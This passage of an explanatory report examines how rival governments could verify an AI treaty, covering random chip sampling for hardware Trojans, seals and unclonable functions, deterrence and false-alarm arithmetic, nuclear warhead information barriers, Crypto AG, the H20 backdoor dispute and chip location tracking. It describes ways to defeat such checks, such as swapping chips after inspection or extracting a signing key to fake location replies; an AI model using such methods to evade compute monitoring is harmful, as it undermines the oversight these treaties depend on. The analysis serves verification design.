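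Flashbots suggests another defence, which is to assign chips to buyers at random after the inspection so that the maker can't send a doctored chip to a chosen customer. The joint team could similarly draw lots to decide where each monitoring device goes. This helps only if the attacker needs an altered device in a particular place. If every device handles the secret the attacker wants, an altered one is useful anywhere.

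### Choosing the sample together

Neither government would trust a sample that the other had chosen. Flashbots has outlined a selection procedure for buyers who don't trust a chip's maker. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* contains notes from a workshop on the same problem, whose participants did not arrive at a finished protocol. Two governments could adapt their ideas as follows:

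1. **List every chip.** The owner records each chip's serial number, public key and location. Both governments keep a hash of the list so that nobody can change it after the draw. Inspectors compare the list with the factory's records and the chips in the data centre, because a chip that isn't on the list can't be selected.
2. **Draw lots.** The governments create a random number together, as they would for the network gateway's packet headers, with each committing to its own number before either reveals one. A public program then uses the combined number to select serial numbers. A refusal to reveal should count as a failed inspection, or the side that reveals last could cancel any draw it disliked.
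3. **Take custody immediately.** Inspectors from both sides are already in the data centre when the draw takes place. They photograph each selected chip, confirm its identity by having it sign a random number, and lock it in a container that neither side can open alone. Any delay would give the owner time to replace an altered chip with a clean one.
4. **Split the sample.** Each government's laboratory receives some of the chips. The rest stay in joint storage in case of a dispute.
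5. **Exchange the evidence.** The laboratories exchange hashes of their findings before revealing them, so neither can adjust its report to the other's. They then share the raw images.

Splitting the sample makes each laboratory less likely to find an alteration. If each laboratory received 149 of the 298 chips and relied only on its own results, it would have a 78% chance of finding an alteration that affected 1% of the fleet. For each government to reach 95% independently, the team would need about 600 chips.

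The two governments should agree on how many chips to inspect before drawing the sample, and accept the result. The IPPC considers it unacceptable to repeat a correctly conducted sample in the hope of a different result. It allows inspectors to target suspicious items, but they can't use those results to estimate how common a problem is elsewhere. The treaty team could add to the sample any chips that a whistleblower had identified, and report those results separately.

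Nobody knows *p* in advance, but the team could estimate it by secretly adding chips with known changes and counting how many the laboratories find. Flashbots and the workshop participants both suggest this as a way to catch careless inspectors. But the chip's maker would have to cooperate, and according to the workshop notes, this might create new opportunities for attack. The estimate would also apply only to Trojans like the planted ones.

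### What a destroyed chip can prove

After a destructive inspection, a laboratory may have an image of a Trojan but no working chip. Flashbots points out that such images are hard to tie to a particular chip, because the chip can no longer use its key to prove its identity. A dishonest laboratory could frame the maker with images of a different chip.

The workshop participants considered stopping the analysis halfway and keeping the rest of the chip as evidence. They also suggested adding a physical watermark, or doing the work in public, as officials sometimes do when recounting votes. The joint team's simplest option would be to have engineers from both governments present from the moment a chip leaves its board until the last image is taken. The engineers should keep what is left of the chip, including any layers they haven't removed.

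### Between the inspection and the use

Someone could compromise a chip after it passes inspection by replacing it during delivery, adding a part to its board, or extracting its signing key after installation. Programmers call this kind of opening a gap between time of check and time of use. An attacker can replace a file in the moment after a program checks that it is harmless and before the program opens it, and with chips the gap can last for years.

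One remedy is to spread the inspections over time. Suppose the team inspects a random 30 of the 100,000 accelerators every month, and someone alters 1% of the fleet after the first inspection. With perfect detection, each monthly sample has a 26% chance of revealing at least one altered chip. The cumulative chance rises to 60% after three months and 97% after a year, but the prover could have used the altered chips in the meantime.

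Flashbots also proposes sending every device random challenges, which it would have to sign within a short time. If an attacker needed several hours to extract the key and destroyed the chip doing so, the device would miss a challenge. But network failures would also cause missed challenges, and the method would not catch an attacker who could extract the key while the chip was running. The challenges might even help such an attacker, because the device would use its key more often and could leak more information about it through its power use or emissions.

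A protective cover also hides the chip from later inspectors, who can confirm that the cover is intact but not that the chip underneath was clean. Flashbots suggests deciding at random whether a second inspector sees a chip before or after the maker or first inspector covers it, and destroying a few extra chips as a further check.

### Seals, enclosures, unclonable functions, cameras and guards

A seal can show that someone has opened a container. An attacker may try to open the container without visibly damaging the seal, or replace the seal with a copy. Inspectors can make copying harder by using seals with random patterns and comparing each seal with earlier photographs of it.

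A more ambitious option is an enclosure that erases its keys when someone tries to open it, like the one in the flexHEG proposal. An attacker would look for a way in that the sensors don't cover, or try to disable the sensors first. Making the sensors very sensitive would make this harder, but an accidental knock could then erase the keys.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The team could record the output of a chip's PUF during inspection and check it later to confirm that the chip was still the same one. According to Flashbots, this depends on three claims: nobody can make two identical PUFs, anyone who tries to read a PUF physically will damage it, and its output is too random to guess.

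Researchers have found many ways to exploit "strong" PUFs, which can answer a large number of different challenges. Flashbots recommends simpler "weak" PUFs, which only have to produce a stable key, but wants independent teams to test them rigorously. It also warns that a factory might change the dopants to make a PUF's output less random, which would be very hard to detect with infrared inspection. A PUF can only show that a chip is the same one that was inspected, so it doesn't protect against a Trojan that was already present during the inspection.

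Cankaya treats seals, cameras and PUFs as useful extra layers, but he doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. He bases this on his own research and conversations with security experts, and doesn't cite tests of particular products. Still, his doubt is a sensible starting assumption for a device that may spend years in an opponent's building.

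Cankaya would therefore have cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the hardware continuously. They would record who enters the data centre and which devices those people touch, and would also monitor the cables and the outer perimeter. The verifier's sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals and transmit nothing but an alarm. Inspectors would check the sensors and optical parts at random. Because guards can be bribed or threatened, he suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who also watch one another.

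Guarding a perimeter doesn't require full access to the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the monitoring of former missile factories under the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the factories but could not enter the vehicles or the sites. Similar checks would help the joint team notice someone bringing in replacement accelerators, but they might miss a doctored monitoring chip small enough to fit in a pocket.

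### When imperfect checks are enough

None of these measures has to stop every attack if the prover is a covert adversary, who cheats only when unlikely to get caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* as a middle course between two common assumptions in cryptography. The first, that people follow the rules but may try to learn more than they should, is too trusting for rivals. The second is that people may cheat in any way they can, and protecting against that takes a lot of computation.

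Their definition requires honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor, so cheating may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other opens one at random to check that it is correct. This gives ε = 1/2, and using ten copies raises it to 9/10.

The joint team could apply the same idea to a small monitoring chip. For each chip it needed, it would order ten, destroy nine at random by inspecting them, and install the last. If inspection always revealed an alteration, the team would have a 90% chance of catching a maker who had altered just one of the ten. This would be far too wasteful for accelerators but might be affordable for a few cheap chips that compare verdicts.

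Whether 90% is enough depends on how the expected cost of exposure compares with the expected gain, as in the earlier rule for deterring cheats. Let *P* be the overall chance of getting caught, *V* the value of succeeding and *C*, as before, the cost of exposure. If a cheater who gets caught gains nothing, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*P* × *C* > (1 − *P*) × *V*

For cheating to be worthwhile, the gain from success would have to be more than nine times the loss from exposure if *P* = 0.9, and more than 19 times if *P* = 0.95. But if the prover needed only one altered accelerator and the team examined 298 of 100,000, cheating would be worthwhile even if the gain were only one three-hundredth of the loss.

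Imperfect checks are therefore most useful when cheating requires altering many chips or acting many times, and when it would be discovered early enough to matter. They deter less if the government can plausibly blame a foreign factory for the Trojan, since this reduces *C*.

### How false alarms add up

Aumann and Lindell also require that honest parties accuse someone of cheating only if that person cheated. A mathematical protocol can guarantee this, but a microscope inspection can't, because dust and damage can look like changes to the circuit.

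Suppose, for illustration, that one clean chip in 1,000 still appears altered after people have reviewed its images. If no chips in the fleet had been altered, a sample of 298 would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a sample of 2,950 would have a 95% chance. A larger sample makes it easier to find rare Trojans but also makes a false accusation more likely.

Suppose the team carries out 1,000 inspections of 298 chips each, and in 50 of them the prover has altered 1% of its fleet. About 48 of the altered fleets would cause an alarm, but so would about 245 of the 950 unaltered ones. Only 16% of the alarms would come from altered fleets, so a government that treated every alarm as a violation would usually be wrong.

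A retest could remove most of the false alarms. If it confirmed 80% of the alarms from dishonest fleets and 1% of those from honest fleets, about 38 of the former and two or three of the latter would remain, so about 94% of the confirmed alarms would come from dishonest fleets. This assumes that the retest doesn't repeat the original mistake. If both laboratories used the wrong version of the layout, for example, both would report the same false mismatch.

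### From retest to attribution

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to respond to ambiguous findings, from a simple question to a temporary shutdown. For a suspicious chip, the joint team could proceed as follows:

1. **Retest the same chip.** The other laboratory checks the raw images, the remaining layers and the version of the layout. A clean result from a different chip wouldn't settle the matter, because the factory may have altered only some of them.
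2. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides gives the prover a deadline to answer. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful.
3. **Investigate the suspicious area.** Inspectors take more chips from the same production batch, delivery or data centre. The extra cost also gives the prover a reason to avoid careless mistakes.
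4. **Ask for more access.** If the question is still open, the prover reveals more information or lets more people see it. It could begin with its own employees and allow the verifier's inspectors to look only as a last resort.
5. **Attribute the change.** The team works out what the altered circuit does, where it entered the supply chain and who could have put it there.

The pattern of altered chips offers some clues about where the change happened.

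| Where the change appears | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| In the layout and every chip | The design company, its contractors and its design software |
| In every chip, but not in the layout | The mask maker and the factory |
| In one production batch | Changes to the masks or the factory's process before that batch |
| In one data centre | Delivery, installation and the data centre's owner |

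These clues can't show who gave the order. A foreign intelligence service might have planted the Trojan to discredit the prover, or someone in the factory might have acted alone. The commission should therefore be able to report that it has found a deliberate change but can't say who was responsible. The team would still have to remove the affected chips.

A prover could also exploit this uncertainty by committing many small violations, each with a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, even when the evidence remains ambiguous. This might deter such violations, but it would sometimes punish an honest state, so both governments would have to accept the rule in advance.

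In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a stricter rule. If the available checks can't give enough assurance, the owner would have to power off the AI hardware, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that it stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is easier than checking what a running chip computes, but a shutdown would be very expensive for the prover. A verifier could also raise false alarms to slow down its rival, so the treaty would need to specify who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

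## What nuclear arms control learned about equipment shared by rivals

For more than thirty years, nuclear arms control researchers have worked on a problem much like the joint team's. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some warheads. An inspector has to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead, because the other side could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But the warhead's owner, known as the host, won't let the inspector learn how it is built. The host corresponds to the prover in an AI treaty, and the inspector to the verifier.

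So far, treaties have avoided this problem. Agreements between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

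Warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detailed measurement of this radiation would expose most fake warheads, but it could also reveal which materials a real one contains and how much of each. Researchers therefore began developing information barriers, which measure something secret and release only an agreed answer, such as a green light for a warhead and a red one for anything else. A hypothetical design from the British Pugwash Group (2012) puts a simple computer inside an opaque metal box that blocks stray radio signals. A "watchdog" circuit reacts if someone opens the box.

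### Authentication and certification

Both sides have to trust the information barrier, but for different reasons. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that the green light reflects a true measurement. Certification is how the host becomes confident that the device is safe to use near a weapon and won't store or transmit secrets. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that a hidden function could leak the warhead's design to the inspector or make the device approve a fake.

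Steps that reassure one side often worry the other. Before the measurement, the host wants to take the device apart, perhaps without the inspector in the room. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this a prime opportunity for the host to tamper with it. After the measurement, the inspector wants to take the device home and examine it, but the host refuses because the device's memory may now contain the warhead's secrets. A more detailed reading would help the inspector notice a false result but would also reveal more about the weapon.

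In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both sides. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics.

### The Trilateral Initiative, TRIS and the UK-Norway barrier

Information barriers usually test an object in one of two ways. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real, such as one inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Template tests can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but they require storing the recording, which is itself secret.

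The Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002 and ended without any inspections. American researchers built an attribute system for it that tested six properties with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them. Both sides would have had to trust all five, including their commercial processors and operating systems. A later American version used a simple 8-bit chip for the information barrier, but the computer that collected the data ran Windows XP.

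Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed the best-known template system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). One computer handles the secret data and another handles the output, both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. TRIS needs only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energies (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). The American warhead plant Pantex has used an earlier version since 1994 to identify plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, in their containers, so the measurement works in practice. But Pantex checks American material with American equipment, so no rival has had to trust the electronics.

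The United Kingdom and Norway began a project in 2007 to see whether a state with nuclear weapons and one without them could build an information barrier together. The UK government said both parties would need full trust in how the barrier worked. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material. The second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, which helps distinguish weapon-grade plutonium from other kinds. Both countries published the circuit diagrams and software.

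In June 2009, Norway and the United Kingdom rehearsed an inspection in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host. They described the work as a process of building trust and cooperation (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). It showed that engineers from two governments can design an inspection device together. Because the two countries are allies, it was a much weaker test of whether the design could withstand a hostile partner. The device also relied on a modern microcontroller, and publishing the circuit diagram doesn't show what is inside that chip.

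### A barrier built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics easier to trust by using very old hardware. Their prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit boards. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors.

Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502 for two main reasons. The processor is so slow and simple that it leaves little room for a backdoor. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a Trojan to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned, and that nobody has found the Trojan since. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit, and some have built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that it may be the best understood microprocessor at the transistor level.

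The device works as follows:

1. A detector produces a pulse for each gamma ray, and one of the added boards converts the pulse's height into a number.
2. The 6502 sorts the pulses into 256 energy channels until it has counted 262,144 of them. At a typical rate of 2,000 per second, this takes about two minutes.
3. It combines the channels into 12 broad bands and compares the count in each band with the template.

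The comparison uses a simple statistic:

χ² = Σ (*M<sub>i</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*)² ÷ *T<sub>i</sub>*

*M<sub>i</sub>* is the measured count in band *i*, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the template's count, and the sum covers all 12 bands. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the object gives 10,300, that band adds 300² ÷ 10,000 = 9 to the sum. Random variation adds about 1 per band on average, so a matching object should score around 12.

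Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source, which stood in for a real warhead. They then added a weak caesium-137 source to represent a fake and made another 150. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, with an arbitrary pass mark of 100 between them. The program was about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to read in full.

The test was easier than an inspection in some ways. The researchers used small laboratory sources instead of a warhead, and they averaged 150 measurements to make the template, so the template contained less noise than a recording from a single inspection would. The device also had parts that were newer or harder to check than the 6502, including a commercial high-voltage supply.

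They also did not confirm that their 6502 was genuine, leaving that for later work. A cheat could put a modern chip in an old package. The 6502's die measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, and a die of that size could hold about 25 million logic cells at the density of the 28 nm chip in the Bochum blind test. An inspector who opened the package could spot the difference with an ordinary microscope, since the real chip's features are several micrometres wide, but opening the package may ruin the chip. Factories also still make the 6502, and the best argument for trusting an old one, that its makers had no reason to tamper with it, does not apply to a new one.

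### Removing the processor altogether

Kowitt and colleagues object that old computers still run software from memory, so both sides would have to check what is stored there. Their own barrier consists of about 500 parts, such as resistors, capacitors and individual transistors, and has no software. Each part is large enough to examine by X-ray or test on a bench.

The barrier relies on each isotope of uranium absorbing neutrons strongly at particular energies. A pulsed source sends neutrons through the object to a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive first, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit starts charging a capacitor at each pulse and uses the rising voltage as a clock. The circuit lets detector signals through only during an agreed interval, and a row of lights shows the number of neutrons in binary. Only 15 parts carry the raw signal.

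At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the researchers compared highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium, which served as the fake. They counted neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds after each pulse, when uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, when neither material does. Dividing the first count rate by the second gave 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of about six standard errors.

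These results come from the two days on which the neutron source was stable, and from flat plates rather than warhead-shaped objects. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave the detector, cables and neutron source unauthenticated, and accept that someone could tamper with one of the 500 parts before delivery. Still, the circuit is far easier to inspect than a chip. It is also less flexible, because changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding the hardware.

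### Choosing at random from identical devices

Random selection eases the conflict between authentication and certification. The host supplies several identical devices, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the warheads and which to take home. The inspector can take the second group apart, because those devices have never been near a warhead and so contain no secrets. The host keeps the used ones. Since the host doesn't know in advance which devices the inspector will choose, it can't tamper with any of them without risking discovery.

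Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies and the host destroys all but two while checking them. The host then uses the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspector has doctored two copies, the chance that exactly those two survive is

*p* = 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45, or about 2%. But the formula assumes the attack needs both surviving devices. If one doctored copy could leak the secret by itself, it would have a 2 in 10 chance of surviving. The host would need 100 copies to reduce that chance to 2%.

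As with sampling AI chips, the examiners must be able to recognise an alteration, and both sides must guard the chosen devices. Random selection is therefore most convincing for cheap devices with few parts, such as the analog barrier.

### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

Another approach is to arrange the measurement so that the device never records anything secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

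Suppose a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead, and 600 of them reach a detector at one position. That number is secret because it depends on the warhead's design. Before the measurement, the host starts the detector at a count of 400, so that a real warhead brings the total to an agreed 1,000. The host does the same at every other position, with a different starting count each time, so for a real warhead the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector. A dummy that let 700 neutrons through to the first detector would bring its total to 1,100. The excess of 100 is about three times the normal random variation.

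A dishonest host could instead prepare that detector with 300, to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the dummy and which behind a warhead known to be real. Half the time, the false set goes behind the real warhead and shows 900. If the two sides repeat the test five times, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding detection.

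*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a comparison of this kind with non-electronic detectors, which contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The method confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, put a filter of unknown composition in the beam instead. The inspector sees only the combined effect of the filter and the warhead. This reveals slightly more than a zero-knowledge proof would, because the combined figure sets an upper limit on what the warhead contains. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would make that limit useless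 to a spy. Kowitt and colleagues used a similar uranium filter so that even the two numbers their barrier released would reveal little. They also mention a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on this line of work.

These methods mostly solve the host's problem. The inspector still has to know that the detectors respond to neutrons as they should. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that people usually assume this of a sensor's material without checking. They made a sensor whose material is meant to be hard to copy and easy to check.

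### Can anyone prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities?

Cankaya supports his case against mutually trusted chips with a line he attributes to "one review": there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Kütt and Glaser found that earlier projects had struggled to show that their devices contained no hidden switches. Kowitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that current inspection can't rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors with features of about 50 nm. That is probably too strong, since the inspectors in the Bochum blind test found every change on a 40 nm chip. But finding altered cells doesn't prove that a chip has no other vulnerabilities.

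Narrower claims can be proved. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software, but even the proof of the seL4 microkernel assumes that the hardware works correctly. No method extends such a proof through the circuit to the physical chip and also covers every kind of attack.

The line is therefore right about complete proof, but a shared device might still be good enough for a treaty. If cheats fear exposure, a high chance of detection may be enough. Acceptance also depends on governments as well as engineers. No treaty has required two rivals to approve an information barrier, so governments have had little reason to agree on how much inspection is enough. The lack of an accepted device after thirty years is discouraging, but governments have not spent that time examining finished devices and rejecting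 them.

### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failures.

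Weaker systems failed, including the IAEA's original inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. The strongest systems have a clean record, but Baker found only a few known attempts at determined cheating, so that record is limited evidence of how they would cope with it. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) reports that some specialists who test security equipment frequently find measures in nuclear safeguards that look reassuring but do little to stop a malicious adversary.

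Most of the successful inspections Baker describes also avoided the problem of shared electronics. Inspectors counted objects, measured them with tape measures and weighed them. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. When inspectors used instruments, they checked the instruments with seals and calibration samples. Where it can, the joint team should choose a physical barrier or a simple count before it considers a chip.

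Baker argues that states accepted burdens under nuclear arms control like those an AI treaty would impose. They disclosed the locations of missile bases and let inspectors work close to secret equipment. By his rough estimate, inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He notes that inspections expanded gradually, from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities, and from medium-range to long-range missiles.

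But his optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets. The nuclear record is not very reassuring, because information barriers were meant to do much the same for warheads and no treaty has yet used one.

Verifying an AI treaty would also demand more processing than a warhead test, in which the electronics handle a few thousand pulses per second for a few minutes. Cankaya separates simple monitoring tasks, such as comparing bits, from computationally heavy ones, such as repeating an AI model's computations. The table gives rough estimates of how a 6502 running at one million cycles per second would handle both kinds.

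| Task | Work required | Could a 6502 do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two verdicts or two 32-byte hashes | About 600 cycles | Yes, in under a millisecond |
| Add up power readings from a server rack | A few numbers per second | Yes |
| Hash the traffic on a 100-gigabit link | 12.5 billion bytes per second | No: even at one byte per cycle, which it can't reach, it would be 12,500 times too slow |
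| Re-run a model with 4 billion parameters | About 4 billion multiplications per token | No: one token would take more than four days |
| Screen a model's answers for forbidden uses | Complex software, perhaps another AI model | No |

The estimate for re-running a model assumes 100 cycles per multiplication, because the 6502 has no instruction for multiplying:

4 billion × 100 ÷ 1 million = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

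An old processor could therefore control whether a result leaves the building, but faster chips, either paired or jointly inspected, would have to produce the evidence. The joint team could also have a new chip made with large features, which would be faster than a 6502 and still fairly easy to inspect. But its designers and factory would know what it was for, so the team could no longer rely on the chip's age as a reason to trust it.

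A data-centre monitor would also run for years, giving it more chances to leak. A green light that can change once per second could carry nearly four megabytes of hidden data in a year. Honest answers can also reveal information over time. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and power data. The two governments could limit this by releasing one answer per day at a fixed time, which allows at most 365 bits a year, but the verifier would then have to wait up to a day to learn of a violation.

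## Getting rival governments to rely on the same tools

Even if engineers from both sides agreed that a monitoring chip was sound, their governments would still have to accept it. Both have reasons to suspect equipment the other has handled, and the best documented is the Crypto AG case.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. Swiss neutrality appealed to governments that didn't want equipment from either superpower. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used an internal CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

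The machines encrypted messages, but many used algorithms that the US National Security Agency had helped to weaken. The company sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to others, so testing a friendly government's machine would not have shown other customers whether theirs were secure.

Some customers became suspicious. When Argentina raised doubts after the Falklands War of 1982, the company sent a mathematician who was secretly working with the intelligence agencies. He blamed an outdated voice scrambler and called the main machines unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. To learn the truth, Argentina would have needed its own experts to study the algorithm in the machines it used.

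China never bought from Crypto AG, and other governments are similarly suspicious of Chinese equipment. In 2018, Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US export limits so that it could be sold in China. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip and to supply supporting documents.

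The regulator justified its suspicion by noting that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had reportedly said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish any suspicious code, circuit or measurement.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also ruled out kill switches and argued that any secret control would help hackers. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the user manages, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

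The public evidence doesn't show that the H20 has a backdoor. But outsiders can't check Nvidia's denial, because the design is secret and the main die is so large that one electron microscope might need years to image a single layer. Even if inspection found no hidden hardware, Nvidia could still track a chip through ordinary firmware and drivers.

China also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. A joint inspection might not have ended the dispute even if it had found nothing, but it would have forced the regulator to name a specific fault or drop the technical claim.

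### How chip tracking works, and the Chip Security Act

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km away

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server. If smugglers moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smugglers could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive much sooner. But they could defeat the check by extracting the chip's private key and using a computer in Singapore to sign replies in its place.

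Republicans and Democrats introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. These tracking and reporting duties wouldn't by themselves require a remote off switch.

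In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

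On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence act. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Eastland also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China, so the new rules would mostly affect data centres in other countries. Those countries' governments may also want to know what the tracking software does.

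### Imposed features and shared mechanisms

A tracking feature can work and still be unsuitable as a treaty mechanism. The table compares tracking that an exporting state imposes with the kind of mechanism a treaty would need.

| | Tracking imposed by the exporting state | Mechanism under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips | Declared chips on both sides, whoever made them |
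| Who can inspect the design and firmware | The maker, and perhaps its government | Both governments |
| Who receives the data | The maker or the exporting state | Both governments, but only the agreed answers |
| Who can change the firmware | The maker | Both governments together |
| What happens if a signal stops | The exporting state decides | An agreed investigation, with no shut-off that one side controls |

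Publishing the tracking software would help, but a Chinese engineer could confirm what it sends to Washington and still object to sending that information.

The two kinds of mechanism could still share much of their technology. Both need a key that is hard to extract, a reliable list of chips and a way to time replies. A treaty could use the same timing method with servers run by each government, and register a separate key for treaty reports. Both governments would have to inspect the circuit that holds this key.

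It would be better to keep the treaty's data away from export enforcement. China would have good reason to refuse inspections of its data centres if inspectors had to report any smuggled chips they found to the US Commerce Department. The treaty might have to let each side declare such chips without exposing the suppliers to punishment, although an American government would find this hard to accept.

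### What the two governments are discussing

In September 2026, the United States and China discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They don't even use the same name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

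On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

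UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

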